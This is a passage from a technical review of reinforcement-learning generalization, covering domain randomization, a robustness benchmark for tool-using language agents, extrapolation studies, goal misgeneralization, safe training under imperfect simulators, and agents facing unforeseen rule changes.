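DeepMind's agents needed far more computing power than most university groups have. XLand-MiniGrid, which Nikulin and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea in a simple two-dimensional grid, and many copies of it can run at once on one graphics processor. A program first chooses a goal, for instance putting two particular objects next to each other. It works backward from there, adding rules that create the necessary objects out of others, and finally adds rules and objects that don't help reach the goal. The agent doesn't see the rules and has to discover them over repeated trials. Because the program can generate millions of these tasks in advance, researchers can train on one list and test on another, as they do with lists of level seeds. The test tasks still have the same kinds of goals and rules as the training tasks, unless the researchers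 deliberately leave a kind out of training.

Kinetix, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in 2024, varies the body and the surroundings instead. Its tasks are two-dimensional scenes made of shapes and joints, along with motors and thrusters that the agent controls. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch a red one. To do this, the agent may have to make a robot walk, steer a vehicle or keep an object in the air. The researchers trained an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated scenes, favoring those it solved only some of the time, and tested it on dozens of scenes designed by hand.

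The agent solved some of these without further training. When the researchers continued training it on a difficult scene, it learned faster than an agent that started from scratch, and it solved some scenes that ordinary training did not. Kinetix is good evidence that practice on random machines helps with new machines, but it provides little evidence about changes in the rules, since the goal, colors and physics are the same in every scene.

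### Language models that use tools

Language models now also train on variants of their tasks that contain disturbances. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to tool-using agents, which are language models that call other software, for instance to search a database or send a message. The benchmark starts with 199 ordinary tasks and adds 22 types of disturbance, divided into four groups and all based on documented failures of real systems.

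- Four types change the text that the agent reads, for example by adding typing errors or rephrasing a request.
- Six types add a confusing extra tool, such as one with the same name as the correct tool but the wrong parameters.
- Six types attach misleading names or descriptions to tools, for example by giving a slow or expensive tool a name that ends in "Fast" or "Budget".
- Six types make the first tool call fail with an error message, such as a timeout or a refused login.

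Only the last group directly changes what an action does. Zhou and colleagues left it out of training to test whether practice with the other 16 types would help with a type that the agent had never met. They trained a small model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 3,900 examples, all disturbed. They trained another version on a mixture of about half ordinary and half disturbed examples. An earlier project had trained the same model on ordinary examples only, which provides the comparison that the Atari studies and KataGo lack. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model solved. The last row is o4-mini, a larger commercial model from OpenAI.

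| Model | No disturbance | Changed text | Confusing extra tool | Misleading tool information | Failed first call (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no such training | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Trained on ordinary examples | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Trained on half disturbed examples | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| Trained on disturbed examples only | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
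| o4-mini | 70.9 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 38.2 | 43.2 |

Training on disturbed examples did not reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. The disturbed examples included misleading tool information and confusing extra tools. Training on them helped most when tool information was misleading, but had no measurable effect when there were confusing extra tools. When tool calls failed, the success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than for the model trained on ordinary examples, although no training example had contained a failed call.

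Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising result, but part of the gain only made up for an earlier loss. Training on ordinary examples had lowered success on tasks with failed calls from 37.1 to 32.3 percent. Training on disturbed examples raised it to only about 4 points above the level before any of this training, and success on undisturbed tasks rose by about as much. The gap between the two kinds of task therefore barely changed, from 23.7 points to 23.1.

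The improvement seems to come from giving up less often after an error. The model trained on ordinary examples gave up and told the user to try again later in 380 of the 1,194 tests with a failed call, compared with about 240 for the model trained on disturbed examples. Mistaken second calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462, but fewer tests failed overall.

The test rewards retrying, because the error appears once and a correct second call earns full credit. In real use, repeating a call doesn't help if the login is wrong, and it can do harm if the first call worked and only the reply was lost. When Zhou and colleagues let the same timeout recur on up to three calls, the success rate fell from 47.7 to 14.6 percent.

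A second experiment compared two models of the same size and training length. One trained only on changed text and confusing tools, while the other also trained on misleading tool information. The model trained on ordinary examples had solved 18.8 percent of the tests with misleading information. The model trained on the two other disturbances solved 23.0 percent, and the model trained on all three solved 30.3 percent. Training on the two related disturbances therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that came from training on all three.

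The statistical tests support both steps of this improvement, but they account only for the choice of test tasks. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and another training run could give somewhat different results. In the held-out groups, as in the included ones, the correct action is nearly always to call the same tool that would have been correct without the disturbance. None of the test tasks required the agent to abandon the usual answer because the rules had made it wrong.

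## What happens outside the trained range

A policy can end up outside its trained range when a quantity that varied in training goes past its limit, or when something that training kept constant changes. Suppose a delivery robot trained with loads of up to 5 kilograms. It has learned to take shorter steps with heavier loads, so if it has to carry 7 kilograms, taking even shorter steps may be enough. But if the load is a half-full tank of water, the robot has had no reason to learn to respond to the sloshing, because no load in training sloshed.

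Performance often declines gradually when a quantity that was varied in training moves beyond its trained range. If something that training kept fixed changes, a policy may cope, fail at once, or continue smoothly toward the wrong result.

### Past the limits of a varied quantity

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared six learning algorithms on six simulated tasks. The agent balances a pole on a cart in CartPole, drives a car up a hill in MountainCar, swings up a two-part pendulum in Acrobot, and holds a single pendulum upright in Pendulum. The other two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, use the two-legged and one-legged robots from the adversarial training experiments.

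Each task had two or three physical quantities that could vary, and three versions. The table gives the values for HalfCheetah.

| Quantity | Fixed version | Random version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

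In the random and extreme versions, a program draws new values at the start of every episode. Every quantity in an extreme episode is extreme, so an unusually weak motor never appears with an ordinary torso. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

One study measured how often the agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 meters or keeping the pole up for at least 195 of 200 steps. Returns would have been harder to compare, because a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward, even if it walks just as far.

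Packer and colleagues used two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, neither designed for varied conditions. They ran each with a memoryless network and with a recurrent one. They also combined each with EPOpt, which trains on the worst variants, and with RL², which trains a recurrent network to adapt. An RL² agent stays in the same variant for two episodes, keeps its memory from the first to the second, and receives its previous action and reward as inputs. In testing, they counted only its second episode, when it had already had a chance to learn about the variant.

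Packer and colleagues trained each agent for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000. They tuned each algorithm's settings separately and repeated the whole procedure five times, for a total of 49,410 experiments. They report three scores.

- The default score comes from agents that trained and took their tests on the fixed version.
- The interpolation score comes from agents that trained and took their tests on the random version.
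- The extrapolation score combines three results. Agents trained on the fixed version took tests on the random and the extreme versions, and agents trained on the random version took tests on the extreme one. The score is the geometric mean of the three success rates, which is the cube root of their product.

The table gives the averages over the six tasks, as percentages.

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
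|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Memoryless | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Memoryless | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Memoryless | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Memoryless | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
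| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the plain algorithms generalize better than the two methods designed to improve generalization. This is mostly right, but EPOpt with PPO and a memoryless network is an exception. It had the best interpolation score and beat PPO alone on every score. Its extrapolation score was about 4 points below A2C's, which is less than the standard deviation of nearly 6 points between its own runs.

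Of the other special methods, EPOpt with A2C rarely learned the tasks even under fixed conditions, and neither did RL² on most of them. Their low extrapolation scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that had learned to adapt would do outside its training range. RL²'s recurrent network was part of the problem, since PPO alone also did badly with one. Its extra inputs also seem to have hurt. When Packer and colleagues cut RL²'s trials to a single episode, RL² with A2C differed from ordinary recurrent A2C only in receiving its previous action and reward, and a signal that an episode had ended. It still had a lower extrapolation score, 55.8 against 60.8.

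RL² clearly worked in only one case, Pendulum with A2C, where it succeeded in 99.8 percent of tests inside the range and had an extrapolation score of 81.8. The ordinary recurrent network scored 79.6 on extrapolation and the memoryless one 90.3, so learning to adapt gave no clear advantage there either. But 15,000 episodes is far less training than the months of simulation used for the Rubik's cube hand.

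#### Differences between the tasks

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives interpolation and extrapolation scores for the three most successful combinations with a memoryless network.

| Task | A2C, interpolation | A2C, extrapolation | PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt with PPO, interpolation | EPOpt with PPO, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
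| CartPole | 100.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 73.6 |
| MountainCar | 84.1 | 89.7 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| Acrobot | 72.9 | 66.6 | 72.8 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 65.1 |
| Pendulum | 99.9 | 90.3 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 54.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 92.0 | 40.5 | 95.0 | 38.5 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 11.0 | 1.6 | 39.7 | 10.4 | 80.8 | 21.4 |

On the two walking robots, which most resemble real robotics, EPOpt with PPO did best both inside and outside the range. A2C had a higher average because of its results on CartPole and Pendulum.

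Only one of the three success rates in the extrapolation score comes from agents trained on varied conditions, so the score doesn't directly measure how those agents do outside their training range. It does set a lower limit. The cube of the score is the product of the three rates, and because no rate can exceed 100 percent, each must be at least as high as that product. On CartPole, A2C scored 93.6, so agents trained on the random version must have succeeded in at least 0.936³, or 82 percent, of extreme episodes. The limit is 74 percent on Pendulum and only 7 percent on HalfCheetah, which is too low to be informative.

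In MountainCar, agents did better on extrapolation than on interpolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme version was mostly easy because it included many light cars with strong engines, and a plot of reward against mass and engine strength supported this. A test outside the trained range is therefore not always harder than one inside it, though in Pendulum the extreme settings were harder.

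Varied training also changed how the agents moved. In videos of HalfCheetah, policies trained on the fixed version ran with a fairly level body. Those trained on the random or extreme versions leaned forward and took short, stiff steps, which made them slower but harder to knock over, and they could recover after falling on their faces. This is again the compromise of a single cautious policy, and it may explain why training on a moderate range gives some protection just beyond that range.

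#### A sweep from 2026

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* separates the effect of the range's width from that of the test. It tested policies both on variants close to the default and on *shifted* variants, which differed more from it. The table gives the ranges for body mass as multiples of the default. Joint damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's parts varied in the same way.

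| Training range | Body mass in training | Shifted tests (0.70 to 0.85, or 1.15 to 1.30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Outside |
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 | Outside |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 | Partly outside |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 | Inside |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 | Inside |

Policies trained on the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently do better on the shifted tests than those trained on the narrow and moderate ranges, which suggests that having trained on a variant was not what mattered most. In a task where a simulated finger keeps an object spinning, policies trained on the narrow range did well on the shifted variants, although their training had included none of them.

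The moderate range also overlapped less with the tests than its name might lead readers to expect. It covers a third of the shifted values for mass and motor strength, three sevenths for damping, and half for friction and length. If the tests drew each quantity evenly and independently, all five would fall inside the moderate range in only about 1 percent of test variants.

Wider ranges are harder to learn, and at these distances the performance lost to that difficulty could be as large as the loss from being outside the range. For each setting, the sweep tested only the best of several training runs, so the results show how well a range can work rather than how well it usually works. The sweep also used just 15 shifted variants, all in simulation.

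### Estimating what lies just beyond the range

If a world changes smoothly with some quantity, a program can estimate what would happen at values it has never simulated. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses this to prepare a policy for nearby variants while training it in only one.

Many algorithms learn a function Q, where Q(s, a, c) is the return that the policy can expect in variant c if it takes action a in state s. The *Bellman equation* breaks this return into the next reward and everything after it:

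Q(s, a, c) = E[ R + γ × Q(s′, a′, c) ].

R is the reward for the step, s′ the state that follows, a′ the policy's next action, and γ the factor that shrinks later rewards. In a variant that training never simulated, R and s′ are unknown. The *context-enhanced Bellman equation* replaces them with estimates that follow a straight line from the training variant c₀. When the next state depends on the action without any randomness, the estimate is

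s′ ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + (∂f/∂c) × (c − c₀),

where f gives the next state and ∂f/∂c is the rate at which that state changes with the variant. The reward gets a similar correction.

The program takes a recorded step from the training variant and picks a nearby variant c at random. It then shifts the recorded next state and reward by these amounts and trains the policy as if the step had happened in c.

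Suppose a puck slides 12 centimeters after a certain push when the friction coefficient is 0.30. The distance is inversely proportional to friction, so near 0.30 it falls at a rate of 40 centimeters per unit of friction. Linear estimates based on this rate compare with the true distances as follows.

| Friction | True distance | Estimated distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10.9 cm | 10.8 cm | 0.1 cm |
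| 0.36 | 10.0 cm | 9.6 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 0.45 | 8.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 0.60 | 6.0 cm | 0.0 cm | 6.0 cm |

Close to the training variant, doubling the distance from it roughly quadruples the error. At twice the original friction, the estimate is that the puck doesn't move at all. Chapman and colleagues prove the same pattern for Q, where the estimate's error is at most a constant times (c − c₀)². They confirm it in a small grid world with a cliff, where they could solve both equations exactly.

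The experiments compared the method with training in a single variant and with randomization that actually simulates the nearby variants, training ten policies per method on each task. On a pendulum task, both the method and real randomization beat single-variant training when gravity or the goal changed. On a running robot whose reward depends on a target speed, both stayed close to their best performance at target speeds from 0 to 2, where single-variant training began to decline. Above 2.6, single-variant training was the best of the three. With a four-legged robot that had to run in a given direction, the method did about as well as real randomization for most directions.

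The method can therefore replace simulating nearby variants, which is useful when each new variant takes a lot of work to build. However, the policy has to receive the value of c, which must stay constant through the episode, and the program needs the rates at which the next state and reward change with c. These rates don't exist for a rule that is either on or off.

The proof also restricts the discount factor γ. If a small change in the state produces equally large changes in the next state and the policy's action, γ must be below 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. Many programs use a γ of about 0.99, and in this case the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

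### Changes that training gave no reason to notice

Since the coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, ordinary levels can't show whether an agent looks for it or just runs right. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this by moving the coin to random places in the level. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran to the right end and ignored the coin.

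Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what its designers wanted. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner during training, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key always made sense. When the test levels had more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

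When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, agents ran past it less often as the share of such levels grew. More levels from the original generator would not have helped, because it always put the coin on the right, and a million such levels give agents no more reason to look for the coin than a hundred do.

A failure like this can be hard to spot. A walking robot whose motors are too weak visibly stumbles, but an agent that runs past the coin moves as competently as it did in training.

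#### Thin ice

A policy with memory can misread evidence outside the trained range, because it learned in training what that evidence means. The floor robot with memory takes one slow step and speeds up if the step has its normal length. Suppose the building now has a third kind of floor, thin ice that holds at low speed. A slow step on it earns 4 and feels exactly like a step on firm ground, so the robot speeds up. A fast step breaks the ice, and the robot slips and loses 20.

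The robot's first step has its normal length, so it takes the floor for a firm one and speeds up. If it never revises that conclusion, the other 19 steps each cost 20, and it finishes with

4 − 380 = −376.

If it slows down after its first loss, it finishes with 4 − 20 + 18 × 4 = 56. A robot that always moves slowly, with no memory or inference, gets 80.

Training varied the floor but not the relationship between how a slow step feels and how a fast step turns out. If the first step felt normal, the ground was always firm, so the robot gained nothing by continuing to check. The theoretical limits on such a policy's loss don't apply either, because they assume that the real variant is one that training could have drawn.

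Using memory can still be worthwhile. Suppose a fraction q of the floors that feel firm are thin ice. A robot that never revises its conclusion averages 194 − 570q on these floors, which is above 80 when q is below 0.2. A robot that slows after its first loss averages 194 − 138q, which stays above 80 until q is about 0.83. So revising matters far more than getting the first guess right, provided that the first fast step doesn't drop the robot through the ice.

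#### A rubber glove and tied fingers

The robot hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube kept working with a rubber glove on and with fingers tied together, which is the best-known evidence that a policy can cope with changes nobody simulated.

A glove changes the friction and shape of the fingertips, and tied fingers limit how far some joints can move. Training had varied friction and joint limits widely, so the effects of the glove and the tied fingers on the cube were probably partly within the trained range, even though training had included neither.

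Since Akkaya and colleagues didn't measure the drop in performance, these trials show only that an unlisted change doesn't have to cause an immediate collapse. Every trial also kept the same goal and the same basic connection between a finger's push and the cube's movement, so none tested a cube that turned the opposite way when pushed.

### Almost correct simulators and safety limits

Even a small step outside the trained range can matter when a policy also has to respect a limit. For example, a robot may have to keep its expected number of collisions below some figure while earning as much reward as it can. Designers can express such a limit by assigning each step a second number, separate from the reward, and capping the expected total. Domain randomization can then require the policy to stay under this cap on average over the simulated variants.

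*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this isn't enough, however close the simulators are to reality. In a version of its example with a story added, a robot chooses once between two doors. Either door can lead to a workshop or a storeroom, and the robot stays in the room it reaches. At every step in the workshop, it earns a reward of 1 and takes 1 unit of wear. In the storeroom it gets neither.

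All the simulators underestimate the chance of reaching the workshop by a small amount ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.9. The total wear in the workshop is then 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9 units.

| Door | Chance of workshop, simulated | Chance of workshop, real | Expected wear, simulated | Expected wear, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

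In simulation, the left door just meets the budget of 4.95 and earns more than the right door, so training settles on the left. In reality, the left door goes over the budget and only the right door is safe. Every simulator makes the same error, so sampling them in different proportions does not change which door training picks.

The same happens for any ε above zero, up to a quarter, if the budget is set so that the left door exactly meets it in simulation. In this example the robot exceeds the budget by only 9ε, or 0.009 units when ε is 0.001. The proof therefore shows that an imperfect simulator, however accurate, can't guarantee that the robot stays within the budget, but it doesn't show that good simulators lead to large violations. Small errors matter more when consequences last longer, and with a γ of 0.99 the excess would be 99ε.

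#### Adding a penalty for doubt

As and colleagues also prove that the real cost can't exceed the average simulated cost plus a penalty, which grows with the difference between simulated and real outcomes in the situations the policy visits. In the example, the penalty is 0.45 for either door. The sum is 4.95 for the right door, which meets the budget, and 5.40 for the left door, which doesn't, so a policy that keeps the sum within the budget chooses correctly.

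Nobody knows in advance how much the simulators differ from reality, so the SPiDR training method estimates this from how much the simulators disagree with each other.

1. The program draws variants and runs the policy in them, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. At each step, it also tries the same action from the same state in n further variants, and records the next state in each.
3. It adds up the variances of these predictions, one for each number that describes the state. The sum is v(s, a), which is large where the variants lead to different results.
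4. It replaces the cost c(s, a) of the step with c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a), where λ sets the weight of the penalty, and trains the policy to stay within the budget.

SPiDR was tested on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, with five real trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. Policies from ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but clearly broke it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies kept within it. SPiDR's policies also got more reward on the car, because the ordinary policies often overshot the target, and about as much on the four-legged robot.

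SPiDR also stayed within the limit in all six simulated tasks, while ordinary randomization exceeded it in all six. In one task, a car race, the training simulator left out some effects that the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit there, so its caution also covered some effects that no variant contained. Setting n to 8 was enough in the three tasks where different values were tested, and values up to 32 added little training time.

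The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch. As and colleagues show that disagreement between the simulators can serve as an upper limit on the mismatch if, among other conditions, the real world is close to the average of the simulated variants. Errors that all the simulators share don't show up as disagreement.

In the floor example, if training includes firm ground and ordinary ice, the simulators predict different results for a fast step. With a large enough penalty, the policy learns to go slowly and crosses thin ice unharmed, even though nobody simulated it. If training had included only firm floors of different colors, all the simulators would have predicted the same safe result, the penalty would have been close to zero, and the robot would have gone onto the thin ice at full speed.

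## Whether rule variants can prepare an agent for a change nobody listed

A person who knows Monopoly well may join a family that plays by house rules, perhaps with some cards removed from the deck or different rules for young children. If nobody mentions this, the guest finds out only when a move has an unexpected result. Peng and colleagues note that people who know the original game usually cope, while a reinforcement learning agent can play catastrophically badly after even a small change.

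An *unforeseen rule change* is a change in what actions or objects do, or in what counts as success, that the designers did not include among the training variants. Whether a change is unforeseen depends on the agent's training. A new rule about young players is unforeseen for an agent that has only played by the printed rules, but not for one that has practiced with it.

In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) count something as new to an agent only if the agent has never experienced it and can't derive it from what it already knows. They also point out that many new things don't matter. For example, the height of a lamp may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner, but it doesn't affect the cleaning.

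A rare event under the old rules is not a rule change. Three double sixes in a row are bad luck, but the best way to play stays the same. Switching to eight-sided dice would permanently change the game.

### Changes to objects and changes to actions

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts such changes into types and provides software to produce them. The software works in small grid worlds, where an agent moves past doors, keys and lava to reach a goal. At an episode the researcher chooses, the program swaps the world for an altered one without telling the agent.

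Some changes affect objects, meaning anything the agent doesn't control, such as a door or a key. Others affect actions, altering either the conditions under which an action works or the effect it has. Balloch and colleagues also classify changes by how they alter the length of the best route to the goal. A *barrier* change makes the route longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* change leaves its length the same. The table gives one of their examples for each combination.

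| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Actions | Picking something up takes two commands instead of one | The agent can handle only blue objects instead of only yellow ones | One forward command moves the agent two squares |

If a door starts to need a second key, the agent's old route fails and it immediately gets evidence of the change. If lava becomes harmless, the old route around it still works, so the agent may never find out. Some changes that create shortcuts do disrupt the old policy, though. For example, an agent that suddenly moves two squares at a time may overshoot every turn.

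NovGrid never changes the agent's goal. The paper leaves such changes to other fields, although rule variants can also change the goal, as they do in XLand's games.

### The twenty-first rule

Suppose a grid world has twenty rules that can each be on or off, such as whether lava is harmful and whether a door locks behind the agent. Together they make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rule sets. An agent could practice under all of them, since the CoinRun agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million.

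Suppose an agent trains on variants of a game with twenty rules that can each be on or off, which gives 1,048,576 possible rule sets. A twenty-first rule is then added that makes a key break after one use. Keys lasted forever in all the earlier rule sets, so the agent has never had to plan around a broken one.

Training maximizes the average return over the variants it can draw, and keys never break in any of them. Two policies could act identically until a key breaks, after which one looks for another key and the other keeps trying to unlock the next door. Both have the same average return over the training variants, so training does not favor the one that looks for another key. What the agent does after a key breaks depends on how its network happens to extend what it learned to a situation it never met.

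Adding the new rule to the list fixes this case, but it doubles the number of rule sets to 2,097,152 and does not prepare the agent for a twenty-second rule.

The argument is strongest when the new rule has nothing in common with the training. Many new rules do share something with it, so it helps to ask whether a rule recombines parts the agent knows or adds one it doesn't. If training has varied which key opens a door and whether lava is harmful, for example, the agent might know those parts.

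- If the key changes and the lava becomes safe at the same time, and these two changes never occurred together in training, the agent meets a new combination of known parts. It has practiced a response to each.
- If the door now needs two keys at once, an agent that has learned to try the keys one at a time will see every key fail. But if it once had to carry two objects to cross a bridge, it has already practiced carrying two things because a rule requires it, and the door becomes a new use of a known part.
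- If the door opens only for an agent that has waited in front of it for ten steps, nothing in training made waiting useful, and the rule adds a new part.

The same rule can therefore recombine familiar parts for one agent and introduce a new part to another. Goel and colleagues make the same distinction by requiring that the agent can't derive the change from what it knows. This condition is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can list everything a network can derive.

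### What variety might teach instead

The argument for training over rule variants is that an agent can discover a rule it has never practiced. A policy with memory that trains on too many rule sets to memorize may learn to try something, watch the result, and revise. If that procedure is general enough, it will also uncover a rule nobody listed.

How general the procedure becomes depends on what training rewards. Suppose six keys lie beside a locked door, and in every training episode the right key is red, yellow or blue. Then the rules change, and the right key is green, gray or purple. The table compares three ways of searching, assuming the agent never tries the same key twice.

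| Way of searching | Average tries in training | Average tries after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the red, yellow and blue keys | 2 | Never opens the door |
| All six keys in random order | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Red, yellow and blue first, then the rest | 2 | 5 |

Training favors an agent that ignores the three keys that never work over one that tries all six, because it opens the door sooner. Trying those three only after the usual keys fail wouldn't slow the agent down, but training can't teach it to do this, since one of the usual keys always works. If the green key, one of those three, were right in even one episode in fifty, training would reward the agent for trying it when the usual keys fail.

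Supporters of coverage can answer that this example is too small. With six keys, a network can easily store which ones are worth trying. With billions of varied tasks, it can't store such a list for each, so the simplest thing to learn may be a general habit of experimenting. Akkaya and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they widened the range of physics in their cube simulator far beyond any plausible measurement error. Whether the idea also holds for rules has to be tested.

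Researchers who study open-ended training are the main supporters of this view. Jiang argues that plain randomization over a large space of simulated worlds is not enough, partly because someone has to make arbitrary assumptions about how often each world appears. He proposes that the training process generate new challenges at the limit of the agent's ability. Given a "sufficiently expressive design space", he expects this to prepare agents in simulation for an open-ended real world. His claim depends mostly on that condition, because a space of tasks without breakable keys is not expressive enough to prepare an agent for them. The DeepMind teams behind XLand take a similar approach.

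Researchers on open-world learning doubt that anybody can build a set of rule variants that covers every possible change. Goel and colleagues describe the range of possible novelties as unbounded, and Peng and colleagues write that an agent could face a nearly infinite number of altered games. They conclude that an agent has to detect a change and then adapt to it quickly. Their conclusion doesn't imply that varied training is useless, and their experiments don't test whether it is.

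### Experiments with agents that knew one set of rules

Goel and colleagues tested agents in a grid world modeled on the video game Minecraft, where the agent has to make a pogo stick. In the simplified task, it breaks platinum and diamond blocks with a pickaxe, collects rubber from an oak log, exchanges platinum for titanium with a trader, and assembles everything at a crafting table. The learning agents trained in this one world for 4 million steps, until they succeeded every time. Then the researchers made one of five changes.

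- The tree breaks only if the agent uses an axe.
- The agent has to leave one empty square between itself and the trader.
- A fence surrounds every oak log, and the agent has to break it first.
- The crafting table is on fire, and the agent has to fetch a bucket of water.
- A new chest holds all the ingredients for the pogo stick.

The experiment compared an ordinary learner, which kept training after the change, with a hybrid agent. The hybrid follows a plan based on explicit rules and starts to learn only when a step of the plan fails. The table gives averages over ten runs.

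| Change | Learner's success right after the change | Learner's steps to recover | Hybrid's success right after the change | Hybrid's steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 0% | 114,240 | 31% | 68,160 |
| Trader | 6% | 350,880 | 50% | 96,480 |
| Fence | 0% | 701,760 | 59% | 66,400 |
| Fire | 0% | 127,200 | 0% | 252,000 |
| Chest | 99% | None needed | Unaffected | None needed |

Success fell sharply after every change except the chest, which didn't interfere with the old way of doing the task. The learner could carry over little of what it knew to the fence. It could already break blocks, but its success rate fell to zero when it had to break this new kind of object first.

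Recovery was also slow. A robot taking one action per second would need about four days to adapt to the trader's new distance. Goel and colleagues write that the hybrid agents adapted faster after every change, but in their figures for the burning table, the ordinary learner needed only about half as many steps as the hybrid agents.

*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) used NovGrid's DoorKeyChange to compare eleven exploration methods, which get a learning agent to try actions other than those it currently rates highest. Some add randomness, while others give the agent a bonus for reaching states that it has rarely seen or can't predict. A yellow key opened the door for the first 5 million steps, then stopped working and was replaced by a different key. Performance often dropped after the change, and the agents recovered at different speeds, not always to their old level.

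Balloch, whose dissertation includes the same study, reports that NoisyNets, a method that adds random noise to the network's weights, recovered well from the change of key. It was also one of the two best methods when a simulated walking robot's thighs suddenly became longer. When lava became safe, only some methods ever found the shortcut across it.

These rankings call for some caution because the measure of recovery speed counts only runs that mastered both the old and new rules. A method that recovers quickly in a few runs and fails in the rest can look better than it is.

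*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, a system meant to speed up an agent's recovery after a change. It keeps an explicit list of rules alongside its neural policy, for example that the agent can unlock a door if it stands in front of it with the yellow key. When the results of the agent's actions contradict a rule, WorldCloner corrects the list. The policy then trains partly in the actual environment and partly in a simulation that follows the corrected rules.

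They compared WorldCloner with PPO, which learns only from real steps, and with DreamerV2, which trains its policy entirely inside a neural model of the world. The table shows the average number of real steps each method needed to recover, over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
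| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 learned about the new key fastest, although it needed about 230 times as many policy updates as WorldCloner. But it never discovered that the lava was safe, even after 2.5 million further steps. Its model still predicted that lava was harmful, and the long way around still led to the goal, so the agent never stepped on the lava and never got the evidence to correct its model. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their actions varied a little, but they needed more than 25,000 steps to react.

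Before the change, all the learning agents in these three studies had trained under a single set of rules. The results show how slowly such agents relearn, and that some ways of exploring help them, but not whether training over rule variants would have prepared them for the change. An agent that had trained with the yellow key working in some episodes and the blue key in others would find DoorKeyChange familiar, and might well try the second key a few steps after the first one failed.

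### Withholding a kind of rule

Testing whether rule variants prepare an agent for an unlisted change requires two agents with the same network and the same amount of practice, one trained on many sets of rules and the other on a single set. Both agents then face a kind of rule that neither has seen.

In the closest example so far, Zhou and colleagues trained tool-using language models on several kinds of disturbance but left out failed tool calls. This training helped somewhat when calls failed, but the right response was still to repeat the usual call. XLand 2.0's held-out tasks likewise required the kind of experimenting the agent had practiced. Neither experiment tested a new rule that punishes a habit rewarded in every training variant. For example, keys could become breakable after an agent has learned to always use its key on the nearest door.

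Researchers could run a sharper test with NovGrid by training an agent on ten of its eleven example changes, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each change. Most of these tests would involve recombining familiar parts, because the training changes would resemble the one left out. Training only on changes to objects and testing on changes to actions would come closer to testing an agent on a new part. In both cases, the comparison agent would have to train for equally long so that the effect of variety could be separated from the effect of practice.

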